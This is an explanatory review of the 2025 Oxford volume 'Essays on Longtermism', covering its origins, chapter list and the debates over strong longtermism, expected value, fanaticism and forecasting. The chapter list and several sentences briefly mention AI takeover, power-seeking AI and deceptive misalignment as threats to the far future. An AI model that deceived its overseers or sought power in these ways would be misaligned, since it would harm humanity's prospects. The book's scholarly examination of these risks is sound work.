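# Essays on Longtermism (Oxford University Press, 2025): contents, disagreements and reception

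## How the book was made and what it contains, 2018–2025

*Essays on Longtermism*, subtitled *Present Action for the Distant Future*, contains an introduction and 30 chapters on how much the far future should count in decisions made now. Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad edited it, and Oxford University Press published it on 28 August 2025 as a 608-page hardback and a free PDF. The contributors include supporters and critics of longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe as, roughly, the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the key moral priorities of the present. Longtermists consider thousands or millions of years, while most calls to think ahead concern decades or perhaps a century.

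### The main terms

Carbon dioxide gives a simple example of longtermist thinking, which counts the harm emissions do in the distant future as well as the harm they do sooner. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) point out in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that most of the carbon dioxide we emit today will leave the atmosphere within 200 years, but 20 to 35 per cent can stay for thousands of years longer.

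Much of the book's argument concerns two stronger claims. Axiological strong longtermism is the claim that far-future effects are the most important determinant of how good our actions are. On this view, if a donor has to choose between malaria nets and work against engineered pandemics, the better gift is generally the one that does more for the far future, even if the other saves more lives this year. Deontic strong longtermism is the claim that far-future effects are the most important determinant of what we ought to do, so the donor would generally have a duty to make the better gift. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second by agreeing that one gift does more good but denying that anyone has to make it.

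Both claims usually rely on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Schmidt and Barrett compare saving a hundred lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble has an expected value of a thousand lives (10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹²), ten times that of the certain option, but many people find it hard to believe that the gamble is better.

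An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. A permanent collapse of civilisation would qualify even if millions survived. Schmidt and Barrett avoid the term "existential risk" because they find the line between a non-extinction catastrophe and a lasting change for the worse too fuzzy to be useful.

Contributors do not all mean the same thing by "longtermism". Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, takes it to mean only that our impact on the long-term future should be a major moral consideration. Browning and Veit, in *Longtermism and Animals* (2025), start from a stronger doctrine, close to deontic strong longtermism, on which long-term effects primarily determine whether an action is right. An objection to this doctrine may not apply to Vallinder's weaker claim.

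### From working papers to a book

The book grew out of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research institute for philosophy, economics and psychology. GPI gives 2018 as its founding year, although Greaves was its founding director from 2017 to 2022. It aimed to study unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, impartially understood, and to persuade other academics to study them too. It produced journal articles and a working paper series that was open to outside scholars.

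Six of the book's chapters appear in the Global Priorities Institute's *All GPI working papers* under the same title or nearly the same. They are by Greaves and MacAskill, Tarsney and Wilkinson, Shulman and Thornley, Greaves and Tarsney, Alexandrie and Eden, and Schmidt and Barrett. They seem to have reached the book by different routes. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill's defence of both strong claims, circulated as a standalone paper in June 2021. Greaves and Tarsney already call their working paper, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter, as do Barrett and Schmidt (2022) in theirs, *Longtermist political philosophy* (GPI Working Paper 15-2022). Alexandrie and Eden changed "existential" risk in their working paper's title to "extinction" risk in the book, which is a narrower subject.

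Much of the writing dates from 2022. Barrett and Schmidt's paper came out that September, and Browning and Veit posted a preprint the same year. Shakked Noy, who wrote the chapter on academic economics with Ilan Noy, recalls in the *Summary thread*, an online discussion where contributors introduced their chapters, that they wrote it in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. A later preprint by Schmidt and Barrett lists the published version as part of a 2023 Oxford book, but the book did not come out until 2025. The delay matters more for arguments about new technology than for arguments in population ethics. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, four weeks before publication.

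All three editors had been on GPI's staff, but they do not share a position on longtermism. Greaves, a professor of philosophy at Oxford, co-wrote the leading defence of strong longtermism. Thorstad, an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University, has published several critiques of it. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* argues that the best option is also the best for the long-term future in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. Other papers by Thorstad dispute the arithmetic behind the case for reducing existential risk. GPI published these in the same series as the defence. Barrett, an assistant professor of philosophy and political science at Vanderbilt, works on long-run social reform.

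### The contents

The book's four parts cover whether to accept some version of longtermism, how far anyone can predict and control the far future, which priorities follow from longtermism, and what it would mean for social, political and legal institutions. The introduction is chapter 1.

| Part | No. | Authors | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluating the Case for Longtermism | 2 | Greaves, MacAskill | The Case for Strong Longtermism |
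| | 3 | Steele | Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives |
| | 4 | Gustafsson, Kosonen | Prudential Longtermism |
| | 5 | Mogensen | Would a World Without Us Be Worse? Clues from Population Axiology |
| | 6 | Tarsney, Wilkinson | Longtermism in an Infinite World |
| | 7 | Curran | Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People |
| | 8 | Unruh | Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best |
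| | 9 | Riedener | Authenticity, Meaning, and Alienation: Reasons to Care Less about Far-Future People |
| 2. Predicting and Evaluating the Future | 10 | Bernard, Vivalt | What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future? |
| | 11 | Powell | Taking the Long View: Paleobiological Perspectives on Longtermism |
| | 12 | Kitcher | Coping with Myopia |
| | 13 | Ord | Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory |
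| | 14 | Vallinder | Longtermism and Cultural Evolution |
| 3. Ethical Priorities | 15 | Häggström | The Hinge of History and the Choice between Patient and Urgent Longtermism |
| | 16 | Shulman, Thornley | How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes? Longtermism's Limited Role |
| | 17 | Askell, Neth | Longtermist Myopia |
| | 18 | Greaves, Tarsney | Minimal and Expansive Longtermism |
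| | 19 | Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar | What Would a Longtermist Society Look Like? |
| | 20 | Alexandrie, Eden | Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models |
| | 21 | Geruso, Spears | Depopulation and Longtermism |
| | 22 | Carlsmith | Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI |
| | 23 | Ngo, Bales | Deceit and Power: Machine Learning and Misalignment |
| | 24 | Kuruc, Manley | The Ethics, Economics, and Demographics of Delaying Aging |
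| | 25 | Browning, Veit | Longtermism and Animals |
| 4. Institutions and Society | 26 | Schmidt, Barrett | Longtermist Political Philosophy: An Agenda for Future Research |
| | 27 | John | Retrospective Accountability: A Mechanism for Representing Future Generations |
| | 28 | Stefánsson | Longtermism and Social Risk-Taking |
| | 29 | Noy, Noy | The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics |
| | 30 | Martínez, Winter | The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations |
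| | 31 | Schubert, Caviola, Savulescu, Faber | Temporal Distance Reduces Ingroup Favoritism |

### Steering the far future

A reader who accepts the moral argument of Part 1 still needs a reason to think that present actions can shape the far future in a foreseeable way. Powell approaches prediction from paleobiology, the study of past life through fossils. Kitcher discusses how to influence the future for the better when people cannot see far ahead.

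In a preprint of the chapter, Vallinder argues that research on cultural evolution can help show which changes might last, and that it gives us reason not to fix our values too early. "Culture" here means any information that people pass on by teaching or imitation, from cooking methods to moral norms. It evolves because variants differ, people inherit them, and some variants do more than others to help their bearers survive and spread. On this account, humans owe their success mainly to knowledge built up over generations, and much less to individual cleverness. Vallinder illustrates this with the story of explorers who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1860. They learned from a local Aboriginal group that bread could be made from a plant called nardoo, but they did not know the elaborate preparation that makes it digestible. They grew weaker as they ate it, and some starved.

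Anyone who wants to change the long-term future must make a change that persists despite competition from rival norms and institutions. The change must also be contingent, meaning that competition would not eventually have produced it anyway. These requirements conflict, because a value that needs help to spread may not survive the competition. Preventing extinction avoids this conflict, because extinction lasts without any help.

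Vallinder also considers the economist Robin Hanson's forecast that people who plan for the distant future will gain influence until they dominate. Even if this would happen anyway, hastening it could do good, since such people would start reducing extinction risk sooner. Vallinder admits that the evidence for the underlying trend is thin: chimpanzees and ravens plan hours ahead, early farmers planned a year ahead, and modern institutions plan a few years ahead.

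Vallinder worries most about lock-in, where a value or institution becomes permanent. A dominant state with very capable AI might bring this about. Even democratic lock-in would be risky, because we now find at least some values of almost every past era defective, and our descendants will probably think the same of ours. Vallinder looks favourably on free speech, fairly free migration and rules to stop any one country from dominating the rest, so that different arrangements can compete. But competition does not select for goodness itself. Migration favours places where people live well, but victory in war and high birth rates, which Vallinder also lists as mechanisms, do not necessarily. The proposal therefore depends on somebody designing the contest so that better norms win, and Vallinder thinks we are bad at deliberate design.

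### What to work on, and for whom

Häggström's chapter is about timing. Urgent longtermists want to act now, while patient longtermists are willing to work towards results that may take a very long time. Barrett and Schmidt observe that urgent approaches look better the more credence we give to the "hinge of history" hypothesis, which holds that people today have an unusual degree of control over the long-run future. Two other chapters deal with how far longtermism would change what people already do. Askell and Neth write about longtermist myopia, and Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar write about what a longtermist society would be like.

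The book also covers the size and make-up of the future population. Geruso and Spears use demographic models to examine depopulation, and Kuruc and Manley consider the ethics, economics and demographics of slowing ageing.

Browning and Veit argue that longtermists have neglected animals, who make up most of those whose welfare is at stake. In the *Summary thread*, Browning cites billions of farmed land vertebrates and trillions of wild-caught fish, and says that humans kill more animals each year than the number of humans who have ever existed. If the number of future people makes the future important, the still larger number of future animals should too, especially since many of them are likely to suffer. Browning and Veit discuss ending factory farming, changing the size of some wild populations and improving the lives of the animals that remain. They expect changing human values to achieve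 the most, because lasting respect for animals would influence later policies.

Browning and Veit's claim seems to have become stronger over time. Browning and Veit (2022) asked for serious consideration of future animals and accepted that animal interests might sometimes dominate. In a later summary, Browning calls this likely unless we give animal welfare implausibly little weight. However, the number of animals alive today is only weak evidence about the far future, since farms and wild habitats may not last. Concern for animals would also have to pass Vallinder's first test, despite competition from people who profit from ignoring animal welfare.

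### Institutions

The chapters on political institutions and policy include Stefánsson's on social risk-taking. Schmidt and Barrett make the broadest claim in this group, that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. They define institutional longtermism as the view that we should often give significant weight to institutions' expected long-term effects when judging them morally. Institutions can act on a large scale and over long periods. For example, the US federal budget for 2022 was roughly $6 trillion, and the US Constitution still constrains decisions more than two centuries after it was drafted.

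Familiar objections to longtermism are also somewhat weaker when applied to institutions rather than individuals. A donor to a small research group may have only a tiny chance of making any difference, so the argument for giving can resemble the one-in-a-trillion gamble. A government's chance is usually much larger. We accept that parents favour their own children, but we expect legislators to set such ties aside. There is less reason to worry about asking too much of a ministry than of a person.

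However, someone still has to change the institutions, and Barrett and Schmidt conceded in 2022 that worries about wasted effort, tiny probabilities and excessive demands might return for the individual reformer. That seems right, so we can learn more from the argument about what a good government would do than about what a citizen should do.

The pair became more cautious between drafts, writing in 2022 that the case "is more robust" for institutions and in the later preprint that it "may be". In the preprint they also distinguish medium longtermism, which looks a few thousand years ahead, from full longtermism, which looks millions or billions of years ahead. Full longtermism arguably needs the "time of perils" hypothesis, that extinction risk will fall to a very low rate if humanity gets through the next century or so. If the yearly risk stays high, surviving this century adds little to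 humanity's expected lifespan. Medium longtermism needs fewer contested assumptions, since some institutions could plausibly improve people's lives over the next few thousand years whatever happens after that.

Justice raises a different difficulty because we usually owe it to somebody, and if humanity dies out, there will be no future people whom we wronged by failing to create them. Schmidt and Barrett find several points on which justice and longtermism agree, for instance that unjust institutions tend to entrench themselves and block later improvement. They think the two may still conflict over extinction.

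## The moral argument and its critics, 2019–2025

Most of Part 1 responds to its opening chapter, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which Greaves and MacAskill first circulated as a working paper in September 2019 and rewrote in 2021. The definitions and figures below come from the working papers, mainly the 2021 version, and the 2025 chapter may differ.

The argument about value assumes that the expected number of future people is enormous and that we can act now to predictably improve their lives or make them more likely to exist. If both premises are true, the best use of money is probably whatever does most for the far future, which Greaves and MacAskill take to begin about a century from now. Adding a premise about what morality requires when the stakes are very high yields a duty to use money that way.

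### A vast future and how to affect it

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill made their claim about "a wide class of decision situations", without saying exactly how wide. In 2021 they limited it to what they saw as the most important decisions people face today, which are how a society or a person spends money on any cause and how a person chooses a career. They argue that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They judge options by what the chooser can know at the time.

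If humanity lasts a million years, with ten billion people per century, 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Settling the solar system could raise the total to 10²⁷, and digital minds spread across the Milky Way could raise it to 10⁴⁵. Because these numbers are so far apart, the expected number of future people depends mostly on the largest scenario we do not rule out. Even a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² people to it. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. They sympathise with readers who distrust a result driven by tiny chances of speculative futures, so they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴. The lowest figure leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

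A large future matters to our choices only if our influence lasts, and the effects of most actions become harder to predict with time. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that the world tends to stay in once it gets there. Extinction is the clearest case, and another is lock-in under a superintelligent AI, whether it pursues its own goals or those of a dictator who built it. If we can make a better persistent state more likely, the benefit lasts as long as that state does.

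The argument also depends on counting every future life as much as a present one. If we discounted well-being by 1 per cent a year, well-being after the first century would carry just over a third of the total weight, even in an endless future. Greaves and MacAskill admit that such a modest discount would defeat the argument, but almost no moral philosophers defend one.

### The numbers

The 2019 paper relies mostly on a general argument that the far future is likely to matter more. The 2021 paper includes examples with cost estimates, using malaria nets as the benchmark. Nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

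Greaves and MacAskill start from published estimates of the chance that a pandemic causes extinction within a century, which range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. They average the two lower estimates to get about 1 in 22,000. They then assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by 1%, a reduction of 1 in 2.2 million. Each $100 therefore lowers the risk by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying this by 10²⁴ expected people gives roughly 200 million lives per $100.

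| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With 10¹⁴ people, the pandemic figure is about 0.018, slightly worse than nets, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge. The two options tie at about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ people. The 2019 paper assumed 10¹⁵, which would put pandemic prevention ahead by a factor of seven. The result therefore depends on the population estimate, but anyone who gives space settlement even a very small chance will get an estimate far above the tie point.

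Only AI safety still does better than nets on the lowest estimate, but its figure has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century. This is cautious compared with the median of 5 per cent in a survey of 352 AI researchers. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of these catastrophes, but they acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for this and rely on their own judgement. However, nets would match AI safety only if the product of the two assumptions were 4,000 times too high.

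The calculation also applies to a world that spent very little on reducing AI risk. In 2020, the only major foundation with a focus on the problem was spending under $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether their conclusion would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

They add that a society unsure where to spend can pay for research into what would work, or invest the money for later. A critic who says we cannot affect the far future must therefore hold both that nothing works now and that nobody is likely to find anything that does. This position is harder to defend, but the reply also makes the argument depend on projects that nobody has yet identified instead of projects with estimated effects.

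### Cluelessness

*The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, a reader's comparison of the 2019 and 2021 papers, points out that Greaves and MacAskill changed their minds about the best objection to their argument. In 2019 they thought the best objection was that effects fade with time. By 2021 they thought the argument's weakest points were its cost-effectiveness figures, cluelessness and fanaticism, and they added sections on the last two.

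Cluelessness means being unable to judge whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Even a shopping trip may change who exists centuries from now by altering who meets whom and when. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we have no reason to expect such unintended effects to favour one choice over another, so they cancel out in expectation. Funding AI safety is different, they argue, because it is meant to achieve a particular result, and it would be too pessimistic to think it no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

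Their medieval example is harder to answer. A longtermist in the Middle Ages would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution, and might have backed spreading Christianity by force. We may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill suggest adding a catch-all possibility to the calculation for everything we have not thought of, and say that a choice can be rational given what we know even if we would choose differently with more knowledge. The reply seems right as a defence of the chooser's rationality, but it leaves open what value to give the catch-all, and that value could decide whether the project looks good or bad.

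A related worry is that the probabilities are arbitrary. If only 10¹⁴ people are to come, the risk from AI is 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removes 0.001 per cent of that risk, then spending on AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than spending on bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of estimates unreasonable, but accept that others will disagree. They respond similarly to people who favour using a range of probabilities instead of a single number, saying they doubt that any reasonable range includes a probability this low.

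But 0.001 is still positive. A reader commenting on the same comparison objects that Greaves and MacAskill do not say enough about how their proposals could backfire. Research on dangerous pathogens, for instance, could cause the outbreak it was supposed to prevent. If a project is harmful in expectation under some reasonable probabilities, a larger estimate of the future population increases that expected harm and so does not help justify the project.

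### Tiny probabilities

Fanaticism means letting tiny probabilities of enormous value outweigh near-certain large benefits. Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail, and they offer two replies.

Greaves and MacAskill argue, drawing on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, that the alternative is also hard to accept. The argument uses a series of gambles that starts with a certain, fairly large benefit. Each later gamble has a very slightly lower chance of winning but a far bigger prize. Someone who always accepts the next gamble ends up with a minuscule chance of something vast. To avoid this, we must refuse at some step, where no increase in the prize, however great, would make up for a minute drop in the odds. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity" and show that it leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases.

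The other reply is that the probabilities are not so tiny. We wear helmets to guard against risks such as the one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride, and we don't consider that fanatical. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. But this reply again depends mostly on AI, because the other probabilities are much smaller. Spending $250 billion on the pandemic programme changes the odds of extinction by 1 in 2.2 million, and the asteroid search changes them by only about 1 in 300 billion.

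The reply is also much weaker for individuals. If a $10,000 gift to AI safety has a proportional effect, it changes the odds by one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that few ordinary decisions are comparable. In 2019 their main example was Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 to give away. The 2021 paper starts with the stronger case, society's budget, and discusses Shivani later.

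### Would more people make the future better?

The extinction figures depend on the assumption that humanity's survival is good. Greaves and MacAskill begin with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and they suppose that the average life is clearly worth living. Mogensen examines this assumption in *Would a World Without Us Be Worse?* through population axiology, the theory of how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The chapter is a shortened version of part of Mogensen's report *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

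Many people think it is good to make existing people happier but neutral to create new happy people. On this view, an extinction that nobody suffered from would be no loss. Longtermism would then lose most of its case for preventing extinction, leaving mainly the harm to people alive at the time.

Steele's chapter casts doubt on whether neutrality gets rid of longtermism so easily. *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë's Additions*, a student's reply, quotes the chapter's version of the premise, that having nobody is neither better nor worse than having somebody with positive welfare. This relation has to be looser than exact equality, so that it still holds after small changes. If the two options were exactly equal in value, a world with one extra fairly happy person and a world with one extra very happy person would both equal the world with no extra person, and therefore each other,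 although it is plainly better for the extra person to be very happy.

That looseness causes trouble for people alive now. If adding happy people leaves two worlds without a clear ranking, making present people somewhat worse off may not produce one either. According to the Institute for Futures Studies (2022) abstract for a talk by Steele, neutrality allows enough future good lives to offset even an extreme deterioration in present ones. The philosopher John Broome has called this "greedy neutrality". Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, a handout for the talk, describes neutrality as "no panacea" and advises challenging longtermists on the facts. This goes against critics who, as Wilkinson (2023) describes in *How to neglect the long term*, consider longtermism obviously false on moral grounds alone. Still, strong longtermism requires that sacrificing present people's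 welfare be better than not doing so, and an offset only stops it from being worse.

Greaves and MacAskill have their own reply to neutrality about extra lives. An AI takeover, or a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, could leave a huge population living badly. Preventing it would make future lives better without adding any, and most theories count that as an improvement. The same reply works for someone who expects humanity's future to be bad on balance. However, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 100 lives per $100 covers every AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. The figure should be lower for someone who is neutral about extra lives, who should count only the cases in which many people or digital minds live on and fare badly, plus the harm to people alive today.

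In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue for longtermism without counting new people. A person alive today has a small chance of living for an extremely long time, through treatments that stop ageing or by "uploading" their mind to a computer. A one in 10,000 chance of ten million more years, for example, is worth a thousand years in expectation, far more than anyone's ordinary remaining lifespan. The far-future effects of our actions could therefore largely determine the expected well-being of people who already exist. This would extend longtermism to person-affecting views, which count only what is better or worse for particular people. Greaves and MacAskill dismiss the narrowest of these views as implausible, but the argument would support longtermism even on those views. However, it has the same structure as the gambles above, so anyone who resists fanaticism will also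 resist this argument.

A different difficulty arises if the future is infinite. Adding a finite benefit to an infinite total leaves the total infinite, so total utilitarianism seems to imply that nothing we do makes the world better. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that the size of the future, which supports longtermism, therefore also threatens it. According to *Eternal futures and finite agency*, a reply to the published chapter, they answer that we can still act meaningfully by influencing finite parts of an infinite world. If two futures differ only in how a billion people fare, we can compare those people and ignore the rest. Greaves and MacAskill's calculations then still work, as long as our own influence is finite.

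### From value to duty

Greaves and MacAskill use what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument to get from the claim that an option is best to a duty to choose it. In Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, the main premise is that if some actions have much better effects than all the others, require comparatively little personal sacrifice, and break no serious moral constraint, we should perform one of them.

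Most people accept something similar. Few agree with Kant that we may not lie to save a friend's life, and in wartime we expect people to give up comforts they could otherwise keep. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the decisions they discuss meet the conditions. A donor who has already decided how much to give away loses little by choosing a different charity, and violates nobody's rights. It is less clear how much anyone must give in total. They reply that even if morality caps the sacrifice, rich countries and most people in them are far below the cap. They also deny that the argument would justify atrocities, partly because there is nearly always a less brutal way to achieve the same long-term benefit.

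In *Staking Our Future* (2019), Mogensen objected to the step from value to duty, and specifically to the Stakes Principle, roughly the idea that when enough is at stake we ought simply to do what is best. The objection draws on the non-identity problem. Large changes to policy alter who meets and has children, so the people who enjoy a better future will mostly be different people from those who would have lived in a worse one, and nobody in particular ends up better off. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives the example of Hiroko, who can have a mildly happy child or no child. Most of us would say that Hiroko has no duty to have the child, even if another happy life would make the world better. Mogensen holds that we may likewise have no duty to raise future well-being when doing so benefits no particular person.

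Greaves and MacAskill answer that this argument would also count against climate policy, which changes who is born too. Most of the damage from climate change will fall on people who do not exist yet, but governments clearly ought to act. This is a good reply where people will exist either way and we can affect how well they live. It does much less to show that we must ensure that anyone exists, which is what Hiroko's case is about.

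### What future people could complain about

Curran accepts that future people have the same kinds of claims on us as people alive now, but objects to aggregation, which means adding up many people's small gains so that together they outweigh one person's large loss. In a draft of the chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran starts from contractualism, the view that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and we must weigh their complaints one against another, without adding them up, so a hundred headaches never outweigh a death.

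Suppose that 100 million people each have a 0.005 per cent chance of developing a fatal disease, and we can either protect them all or cure Arthur, who will otherwise almost certainly die. Protecting the group saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But if we look at each person's prospects beforehand, every member of the group has a very weak complaint, far weaker than Arthur's.

We could instead consider what will eventually happen to people, whoever they turn out to be. If the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without protection. Their complaints together justify protecting the group, since contractualists can favour saving the greater number from equal harms. But extinction risks are not independent, because an asteroid would kill either everyone or nobody. No outcome therefore involves 5,000 deaths, and we must discount each of the 100 million complaints almost to nothing.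 Curran's separate article *Longtermism and aggregation* also argues that longtermism conflicts with plausible scepticism about aggregation.

Curran recognises that, by this reasoning, a government should treat one dying patient rather than make safe a volcano that has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing a city of ten million. To avoid this awkward conclusion, Curran judges whole programmes of disaster prevention. Natural disasters happen often enough that a programme will probably save somebody eventually, even if no single project will. This might help longtermists more than Curran intends. A large enough programme against extinction could pass the same test if the risk were high, although a $1 billion project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success clearly does not.

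Greaves and MacAskill reply that we already accept duties of this kind. A Briton who enlisted in the Second World War, or someone who votes or cuts their carbon emissions, makes a tiny difference to any other particular person's prospects, but at least some such acts are duties. In a footnote they concede that none of these people had to pass up the chance to save many identified lives. Curran has that choice in mind, so the reply does not answer the hardest version of the objection.

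### Caring less about distant people

Unruh's chapter, *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, rejects the conclusion of the stakes-sensitivity argument, which leaves room for more limited duties to future people. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, defends duties that do not depend on producing the most value. Floris argues that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons" and so have at least some rights now. Greaves and MacAskill could reply that they ask for less than Unruh's title suggests, since their duty applies only to a few kinds of decision and only where the sacrifice is modest. In those decisions, though, they still require an option that is close to the best for the far future.

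Riedener questions an earlier assumption, that we should care as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries. In a draft of the chapter, *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener finds the usual arguments for discounting the future either unjustified or too weak to undermine longtermism. Riedener instead proposes that our own lives would be less authentic and less meaningful if we cared equally about everyone who will ever live.

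Greaves and MacAskill accept that we may owe more to our contemporaries, but doubt that the difference is big enough to matter. On their estimates, with 10²⁴ future people, pandemic prevention would still beat malaria nets even if we cared a billion times less about future people. With 10¹⁴, discounting future people by a factor of a thousand would leave AI safety only four times better than nets. But Riedener's reasons may not work like a discount. If concern for particular people and projects is part of what makes a life worth living, a larger future population does not obviously weaken our reason to keep that concern. Riedener claims only to undermine the strongest forms of longtermism, and agrees with Greaves and MacAskill that we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now.

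## Prediction, priorities and government, 2022–2025

Doing more for the far future requires some ability to predict it. Bernard and Vivalt discuss this ability in the first chapter of Part 2.

### Forecasting beyond a few decades

The record of long-range forecasts is short. In the 2021 working paper of *The Scope of Longtermism*, Thorstad cites only a few studies of forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead. Those forecasts were reasonably accurate in some fields and not in others. Thorstad knows of no studies of forecasts made centuries ahead, outside a few narrow areas of science. Very few economists or risk analysts will estimate the chance of rare events over centuries.

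We can also learn only a limited amount from old forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review, found many of them too vague to judge. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and their forecasts usually couldn't be compared with those of a simple rival method. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether accurate forecasters were skilled or answered easy questions.

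None of this shows how accurate a thousand-year forecast would be, or that all such forecasts are hopeless. Astronomers, for example, predict the paths of asteroids well over long periods. Because extinction is permanent, the case for preventing it depends mainly on an estimate of near-term risk and a judgement that humanity's survival would be good.

Other effects often fade. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least damaged areas. Thorstad accepts that a few dozen historical effects may have lasted much longer, such as the loss of social trust in the African regions hardest hit by the slave trade, but some of these findings are disputed.

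### The area under the curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a preprint of his chapter, Ord offers a way to compare lasting changes. He draws the value of humanity in each year as a curve over time. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, which equals the average yearly value multiplied by the number of years. A change to the curve is worth the difference it makes to that area.

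Ord describes four simple changes. An advancement moves the whole curve earlier, so that we reach every later stage, say, a year sooner. A speed-up compresses the curve, so that we do in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A gain adds a fixed amount to every future year, and an enhancement raises every future year by the same percentage.

Suppose humanity now produces one unit of value a year, and this soon rises to 100 and stays there for a million years. Reaching that level one year earlier, with the end date fixed, replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 100, a gain of 99. The whole future is worth about 100 million, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds about a million in expectation, roughly 10,000 times as much. Ord's formulas give the other results below, assuming the rise is steady and takes a century.

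| Change | End date fixed | End date moves earlier too |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | +99 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1 per cent | about +50 | about −1 million |
| Gain of one unit a year | +1 million | does not apply |
| Enhancement of 1 per cent | about +1 million | does not apply |
| Extinction risk down one percentage point | about +1 million | does not apply |

If the plateau lasted a billion years instead, the advancement would still be worth 99, while the last three figures would be a thousand times larger. The value of an advancement also depends greatly on what ends the future. The sun would die on the same date however fast we progressed. But Ord's 2024 follow-up, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought), considers a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery, in which case faster progress would bring the end closer.

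The large figures for gains and enhancements depend on passing something like Vallinder's contingency test, which asks whether a change would have happened anyway. Most scientific discoveries fail the test because somebody else would have made them later. Even farming began independently in at least five places. Ord thinks better values could pass if humanity's values are going to become locked in. Preventing extinction passes the test much more easily.

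The framework works only if we can assign value to particular times and add it up, which rules out some theories, such as those that rank futures by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. It also compares definite futures, so it leaves out the possibility that faster progress would carry us past a dangerous period sooner. Greaves and Tarsney also note in their 2023 working paper that the number of galaxies we could ever reach falls each year, so settling space sooner could raise the eventual plateau as well as bring it forward.

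### Is extinction a special case?

Alexandrie and Eden compare extinction with smaller disasters. For each disaster, they divide the percentage of future lives that would be lost by the percentage of current lives that would be lost. The higher this ratio, the more long-term good we do for each current life we protect.

Extinction destroys 100 per cent of both present and future lives, so its ratio is 1. A disaster that kills 10 per cent of people has a ratio of 0.2 if the population then partly recovers and the final loss is only 2 per cent of future lives. The ratio is 1 if the population stays 10 per cent smaller for ever, and above 1 if the initial loss causes further decline. (Alexandrie and Eden's summary in the *Summary thread* has the recovery case the wrong way round.) Extinction therefore has a higher ratio than lesser disasters only if the population would at least partly recover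 from them.

Alexandrie and Eden test this with three models of fertility. In the Malthusian model, survivors each have more land and resources, so they have more children until the population returns to its old level. In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh the cost of another child against their concern for their children's welfare. In the social determinants model, birth rates depend on social conditions.

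If a pandemic kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact, only the Malthusian model clearly predicts recovery. If an asteroid destroys people, equipment and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the three models does, because the survivors have the same amount of equipment and natural resources per person as before, and so the same economic reasons to have children.

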